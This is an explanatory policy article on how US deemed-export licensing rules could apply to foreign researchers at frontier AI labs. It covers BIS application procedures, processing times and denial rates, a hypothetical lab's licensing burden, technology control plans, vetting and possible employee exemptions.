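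Just Security also cites data from MacroPolo, a think tank that tracks where AI researchers study and work. Of the researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences, 38% had earned their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. Those researchers work all over the world, so the figure does not describe the staff of American labs. The same article reports that 72% of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions. That presumably describes a select group, since Chinese companies and universities employ many AI researchers themselves. A Chinese degree also doesn't show that someone is still a Chinese citizen or lacks a green card.

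For the companies themselves, only general descriptions are available. Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* reported that many Anthropic employees are foreign nationals and that foreigners work on the models at every major frontier lab, but gave no number. A licence requirement would therefore affect a lot of people, though any percentage for a particular lab is a guess.

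### Applying for a deemed-export licence

Suppose BIS has listed a training method, and a lab in San Francisco wants to explain it to Li, a Chinese citizen on a work visa.

The lab first looks for a licence exception. One exception, called TSR, lets companies share some technology with nationals of a long list of countries, once the recipient has promised in writing not to pass it on. If Li were British, the lab might be able to explain the method that week, but China is not on the list, so the lab will probably have to apply for a licence.

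The lab applies for the license through SNAP-R, the online portal of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), and attaches a letter of explanation, as the law firm Locke Lord (2024) describes. The letter follows BIS's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). According to Diaz Trade Law, the lab supplies a copy of Li's passport, the address where it will release the technology, the form of the release, and all the technology's uses. It also submits a full résumé covering her education, jobs, research and any military service.

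The letter should also cover whether comparable technology is available abroad. BIS has less reason to refuse a license if foreign developers already use something similar, but a lab that keeps a method secret because nobody else has it can hardly make that argument.

Each application covers one person, according to Just Security. But an older checklist in *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), allowed for several foreign nationals on one form, so a lab with hundreds of applicants should ask BIS whether it may group them.

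The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Nationals* says the bureau reviews the application under the policy for exports to the person's home country. Officials will therefore treat Li's application much like one to send the method to China, even though she will read the file in California.

*BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (Scott 2024), an audit by the Commerce Department's inspector general, describes how licensing officers handle applications for China. They check that the form is complete and verify the parties, the classification, the end use and the end user. They consider the views of BIS's enforcement staff and consult other agencies, which may include Defense, Energy and State. A senior officer then reviews the decision. According to CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing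 Process*, each consulted agency has 30 days to make a recommendation. If the agencies disagree, the case goes to an interagency committee and may then go to a second.

BIS generally approves deemed-export applications unless it sees an unacceptable risk that the technology will reach unauthorised users. The lab can help its case by describing Li's unusual skills. An approval comes with conditions, which may include a technology control plan.

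While the application is pending, the lab has to keep Li away from the controlled work. She can work on something else, but if her team uses the listed method every day, she has to stay out of its meetings, its chat channels and much of its code.

### How long BIS takes and how often it refuses

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combines deemed exports with shipments of goods in its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar year 2025 and took 62 days on average, up from 60 in 2024. It said a 43-day government shutdown had slowed its reviews. In fiscal 2023, it handled nearly 38,000 applications in an average of 38 days and approved 85% of them, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*.

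Figures for deemed exports alone are older. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists statistics on them that stop at 2022. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that in 2020 BIS denied three of 482 licences (0.6%) to release controlled technology to Chinese nationals.

More recent figures are much less encouraging for Li. *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler 2023), testimony by the official then in charge of BIS licensing, put the average processing time for China at about 90 days in 2022, compared with 43 days for everywhere else. BIS and its partner agencies denied or returned about 26% of 5,064 applications for China. Those applications covered ordinary exports of goods, software and technology as well as deemed exports, and the 26% includes applications that BIS returned without a decision, not only refusals.

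Both rates probably understate the risk for an AI lab. Kendler and CSET both point out that companies rarely spend time and money on an application they expect to lose. A lab that suddenly needed licences for its existing staff could not choose only the easy cases. It would have to apply for everyone or move people to other work.

Exporters report much longer waits than BIS does. Zheng (2026), in *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China*, surveyed 31 companies in July for the US-China Business Council. About two-thirds had applications pending for at least three months, and 31% had waited one to two years. Of the companies that answered a question about procedures (apparently twenty), 35% complained of delays to deemed-export licences. Some described trouble recruiting foreign nationals and staffing research projects. CSIS also found waits far longer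 than the official average, though its sample leaned towards semiconductors.

The surveys are small, and companies with stuck applications have more reason to respond. But BIS's average covers only the applications it has processed, so an application that has sat untouched for eighteen months may not affect it. In a July letter posted on the Senate Banking Committee (2026) website, critics of BIS cited reports that it was holding routine applications indefinitely, although the law requires it to resolve them or refer them to the President within 90 days. They partly blamed staff losses at the Commerce Department, which had lost roughly a fifth of its employees.

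### The question on the visa form

A US employer has to consider deemed exports before many foreign researchers arrive. Since 2011, the Form I-129 that employers file with the immigration service has included a certification on export controls for H-1B, H-1B1, L-1 and O-1A petitions. An archived *Deemed Exports FAQ* lists the certification alongside BIS's licensing guidance.

The employer certifies that it has reviewed the EAR and the ITAR, and states whether it needs a licence to release technology to the foreign researcher. If it needs one, it promises to withhold the controlled technology until it has the licence. A lab can normally answer that it doesn't need a licence if the researcher will see only EAR99 technology. But it signs under penalty of perjury, so it should classify its research before answering.

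The answer on Form I-129 can go out of date very quickly, as the June letter to Anthropic showed. A foreign student who stays on to work after graduating can also often start without an I-129, even though the deemed-export rule covers her from her first day.

A work visa can make a long wait for a license worse for the researcher. An employer must generally keep paying an H-1B worker even when it has no work for her. If it dismisses her, she usually has up to 60 days to find a new employer, change her status or leave the country. BIS took slightly longer than that to process an average license application in 2025.

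### A lab of 1,000 researchers

A hypothetical lab shows how much a rule's design matters. It employs 1,000 researchers in California, of whom 600 are US citizens, green-card holders or protected persons. The other 400 are foreign persons: 150 from allied countries, 150 from China and 100 from elsewhere. Forty of the 400 are interns or short-term visitors (15 allied nationals, 15 Chinese nationals and 10 others).

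The table compares three possible rules. It assumes that every researcher needs the controlled material, that each licence covers one person, and that nobody can do useful work while waiting. The second-to-last column uses a two-month wait for everyone, close to BIS's 2025 average. The last column raises the wait to three months for Chinese nationals, as in 2022.

| Rule | Who needs a licence | Licences | Work-months lost, two months each | Work-months lost, three months for Chinese nationals |
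|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control on weights, regular employees exempt | Foreign interns and visitors | 40 | 80 | 95 |
| List entry for a training method, with exceptions for allies | Chinese nationals and those from elsewhere | 250 | 500 | 650 |
| Licence for every foreign person | All foreign persons | 400 | 800 | 950 |

The lab's researchers work a combined 12,000 months a year, so the lab would lose about 7% to 8% of a year's research under the strictest rule and less than 1% under the control on weights. These are upper estimates, because most affected researchers would switch to other tasks. An intern who can't open the weights can still write an evaluation, for example, though someone whose job is training has fewer alternatives if she can't discuss the training method.

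The annual percentage doesn't measure how suddenly the loss would come. Under a letter like the one Anthropic received, 40% of the researchers would have to stop work the same evening. If BIS instead published a list entry and gave companies four months to comply, the lab could apply for licences early and might lose very little. The losses would recur when the lab hired more foreign researchers or developed a new method that its existing licences didn't cover.

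Some researchers could also never resume the work. BIS would turn down about one of the lab's 150 Chinese researchers at the 2020 refusal rate, and would deny or return 39 of their applications at the 2022 rate for all China applications.

BIS might not be able to keep its average processing time to two months. Under the strictest rule, five labs of this size would file 2,000 applications, equal to nearly 7% of all the applications BIS processed in 2025. Of those 2,000 applications, 750 would concern Chinese nationals, compared with 482 licences for Chinese nationals in 2020.

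### The argument for controlling secret methods

Hardly anyone has publicly argued for deemed-export licences on training methods in particular, but the argument is easy to construct. A better training method gives a developer more capability from the same chips, and BIS partly credited such methods for the lead of closed models in 2025. A method can also improve every model a competitor trains afterwards, whereas a stolen weights file provides only one model, which will soon be out of date.

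Methods are also easier to leak than model weights, because an engineer can explain the main idea of a training recipe in a conversation, whereas a thief has to get a very large weights file past a lab's security. Unpublished methods may be the part of AI that the government can still control, since only a few hundred people may know a given recipe, while published papers and open weights are already public.

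Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a strong version of this case in a widely read 2024 essay series, arguing that leaked algorithmic secrets were the most likely way for China to stay competitive. But he mainly wanted much tighter security at the labs, which would cover American staff too. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican on a committee that oversees export controls, urged officials in June 2026 to consider how to stop China and other adversaries from stealing model weights, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026). His request did not concern what a lab teaches its own employees.

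Some administration officials reportedly floated a plan in private to bar foreign employees of US labs from frontier models, according to Just Security's account of The Information's *Anthropic Ban Stirs Concerns at OpenAI and Beyond*. Industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order. The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), also drawing on The Information's reporting, says that after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI's Jason Kwon told staff the company had argued forcefully for being able to hire the best people from anywhere.

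### Why a licence might do harm

Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights could shut out some of the researchers a lab needs to fix the problems that worry the government. He expects it to make foreign talent very hard to recruit in the longer run. Just Security notes that China already recruits researchers through programmes such as Qiming, and that Xi Jinping has set a national goal of gaining an advantage in the competition for talent by 2035.

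The June order is a partial test of the claim about safety work. Anthropic prepared its new filter for Fable 5 while its foreign employees were barred from the model, so a lab can evidently do urgent safety work without its foreign staff for two weeks. The episode doesn't show how much faster the work would have gone with them, or what other projects Anthropic put aside to finish it. A two-month wait for each person would be considerably harder to manage.

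The evidence on recruitment is mostly testimony from employers, who have an interest in avoiding licences. Zheng's respondents reported difficulties, but they came mainly from the technology, manufacturing, energy and healthcare industries, and nobody has counted the AI researchers who turned down American jobs because of export rules. Still, the rules plausibly make recruitment harder, because a researcher with offers from San Francisco and London will notice if only one of the labs might have to deny her access to its models.

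Opponents of controls also argue that a licensing rule can't make researchers forget what they already know. This is a strong objection to applying a new rule to existing staff. Li may already have spent two years learning how the lab trains its models, and if the rule costs her the job, she might take that knowledge to a competitor in Beijing. Explaining a listed method there without a licence would be illegal, but BIS would struggle to detect it. The objection is weaker for future discoveries, because Li can't pass on a method the lab never tells her about.

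The deemed-export rule also does not cover most of the people who could leak a method. In the hypothetical lab, 600 of the 1,000 researchers need no licence to learn it. They need one to disclose a listed method abroad, but they can remember it just as well as their foreign colleagues can. Cremean similarly argues that many controls on AI software would be ineffective and that any new ones should be narrow.

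### What BIS decided about chips

BIS exempted deemed exports from its October 2022 rules on advanced chips, reasoning that the national security benefit of access to foreign talent outweighed the risk that Chinese nationals in the United States would unlawfully pass the technology on. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State cleared the decision, according to Scott.

The inspector general's office warned in October 2023 that the exemption could let the technology reach China's military. BIS asked for public comments, most of which supported the exemption, and then kept it. Commenters wrote that licensing would seriously interfere with recruitment, force companies to remove experienced employees and disrupt their planning.

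Scott did not dispute that choice, but he objected that BIS relied on companies to control access to the technology and had no programme for checking whether their controls worked. BIS officials at first said they did not intend to draw up a plan to reduce the risk, but in August 2024 BIS accepted his recommendation to take proactive steps and proposed more outreach to companies.

This is the best precedent for opponents of licensing, because the departments most concerned with security accepted the argument about talent even though the technology was clearly sensitive. But Scott reported no evidence on how often chip technology had leaked. BIS had judged the risk without measuring it. An AI lab that asks for the same treatment should expect someone to ask how it knows its secrets are safe.

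Fifteen years before the chip rules, the Deemed Export Advisory Committee, an outside panel led by former Lockheed Martin chief executive Norman Augustine, reviewed the whole deemed-export system. It told the Commerce Department in December 2007 that the deemed-export rule no longer served its purpose well and that the government should replace it. The committee wanted stronger protection for a shorter list of technologies, a simpler process for organisations that qualified as trusted, and reviews that considered more of a person's ties than their latest citizenship. BIS still generally goes by a person's latest citizenship or permanent residency.

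The committee wrote long before frontier AI labs existed and relied more on expert judgement than on data about leaks. Its advice could support a control on one exceptionally valuable training method, if officials could describe the method and explain why it mattered more than others, but it does not support requiring a licence for every foreign person.

### Technology control plans and vetting

A technology control plan reduces the number of licences a lab needs by limiting who has access to the controlled material. Suppose BIS lists one training method, with exceptions for allies, and only 30 of the invented lab's 250 affected researchers work on it. If the lab can keep the method within that group, it needs 30 licences instead of 250 and loses about 60 work-months instead of 500.

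The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for management commitment and physical security in a technology control plan. Just Security lists the remaining elements as information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. These plans are routine in industries that keep secrets in drawings and files. A lab would have to adapt them, because an internal model can produce controlled information that isn't in any file. Just Security therefore recommends logging employees' queries to internal models and the models' responses. The lab could also show BIS these logs if it had to report a mistake.

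Keeping a method within a small group hinders research, since labs make progress partly because researchers hear informally about other teams' techniques. If the method is part of the code that every training run uses, separating it may be impractical.

Some work is too sensitive for a control plan alone. The State Department has a policy of denying ITAR licences for Chinese nationals, so a lab may have to exclude them from tests that try to draw weapons information out of a model. Just Security would exclude Chinese researchers only from that kind of work, not from using models generally.

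Vetting, which is one part of a control plan, addresses whom a lab can trust with access. Just Security proposes grading it by the damage a person could do:

- Most employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists.
- People who query unreleased models or run dangerous-capability tests would also answer questions about regular travel to certain countries, continuing contacts there and financial ties.
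- The few who could copy raw weights or switch off a model's safeguards would face something closer to a security clearance, with continuing checks.

This approach tracks risk better than nationality does. A section of the ITAR already applies a similar test to certain transfers, based on a person's substantive contacts with particular countries, and nationality alone is not a bar. A lab could vet its American staff by the same criteria, which would address a risk that the deemed-export rule doesn't cover.

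California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, makes it harder to check employees for foreign influence. If a lab pays an outside firm for an investigative report on an employee, state law requires the lab to describe the inquiry to her in writing, get her authorisation and let her ask for a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment of herself. The employee may object that if she loses the job because of a secret report, she can't correct a mistake in it.

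The federal government may take over some of this work. A week before the letter to Anthropic, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. It lists help with personnel vetting as one possible form of support. Just Security suggests that the government could keep the sensitive information and send a lab only a recommendation. That would ease the conflict with California law but make the result even harder for an employee to contest.

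A lab can't substitute vetting for a licence that BIS requires. Even if Li passes every check, the lab still has to wait for BIS, unless BIS writes an exemption for people who have passed.

### An exemption for employees

BIS could exempt regular employees from the licence requirement, as it did when it listed model weights in 2025. In the hypothetical lab, this would remove 360 of the 400 licences needed under the strictest rule. An employee exemption would also have avoided most of the disruption inside Anthropic in June. Two weeks later, Commerce exempted the company's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5.

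With an unconditional exemption, BIS would be trusting companies whose controls it had never examined, which is the weakness Scott found in the chip rules. BIS could make the exemption conditional on an approved control plan, vetting for the most sensitive jobs, and occasional audits. This would resemble the trusted status that the 2007 committee recommended. It would take some BIS staff time, though auditing five labs should take less than processing 2,000 applications.

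If BIS again left short-term researchers out of the exemption, they would still have a problem, because a three-month internship could end before BIS decided on the license. A lab that wanted a Chinese doctoral student for the summer would have to apply the winter before or give her a project that avoids the controlled material. Exempting interns too would help the lab recruit, but it would also give access to that material to people who will soon leave, often for a university abroad.

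### Guidance on intent to publish

BIS could help some researchers without changing any rule. It could explain on its website whether an ordinary confidentiality agreement disqualifies research from the fundamental research exclusion, and what a company has to put in writing for its researchers to count as free to publish. It could also clarify whether a committee that blocks papers only for safety reasons brings all the research it reviews under the EAR.

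Clear answers would matter most to teams that already publish, such as those working on interpretability. If BIS confirmed that written permission to publish was enough for research to qualify for the exclusion, companies would have a reason to give that permission more often.

The lab would probably need almost as many licences with the guidance as without it, because even these teams work with unpublished weights and code that the guidance would not cover. Li works on the secret training method itself, so guidance about intent to publish would not change her position unless her employer decided to publish the method.
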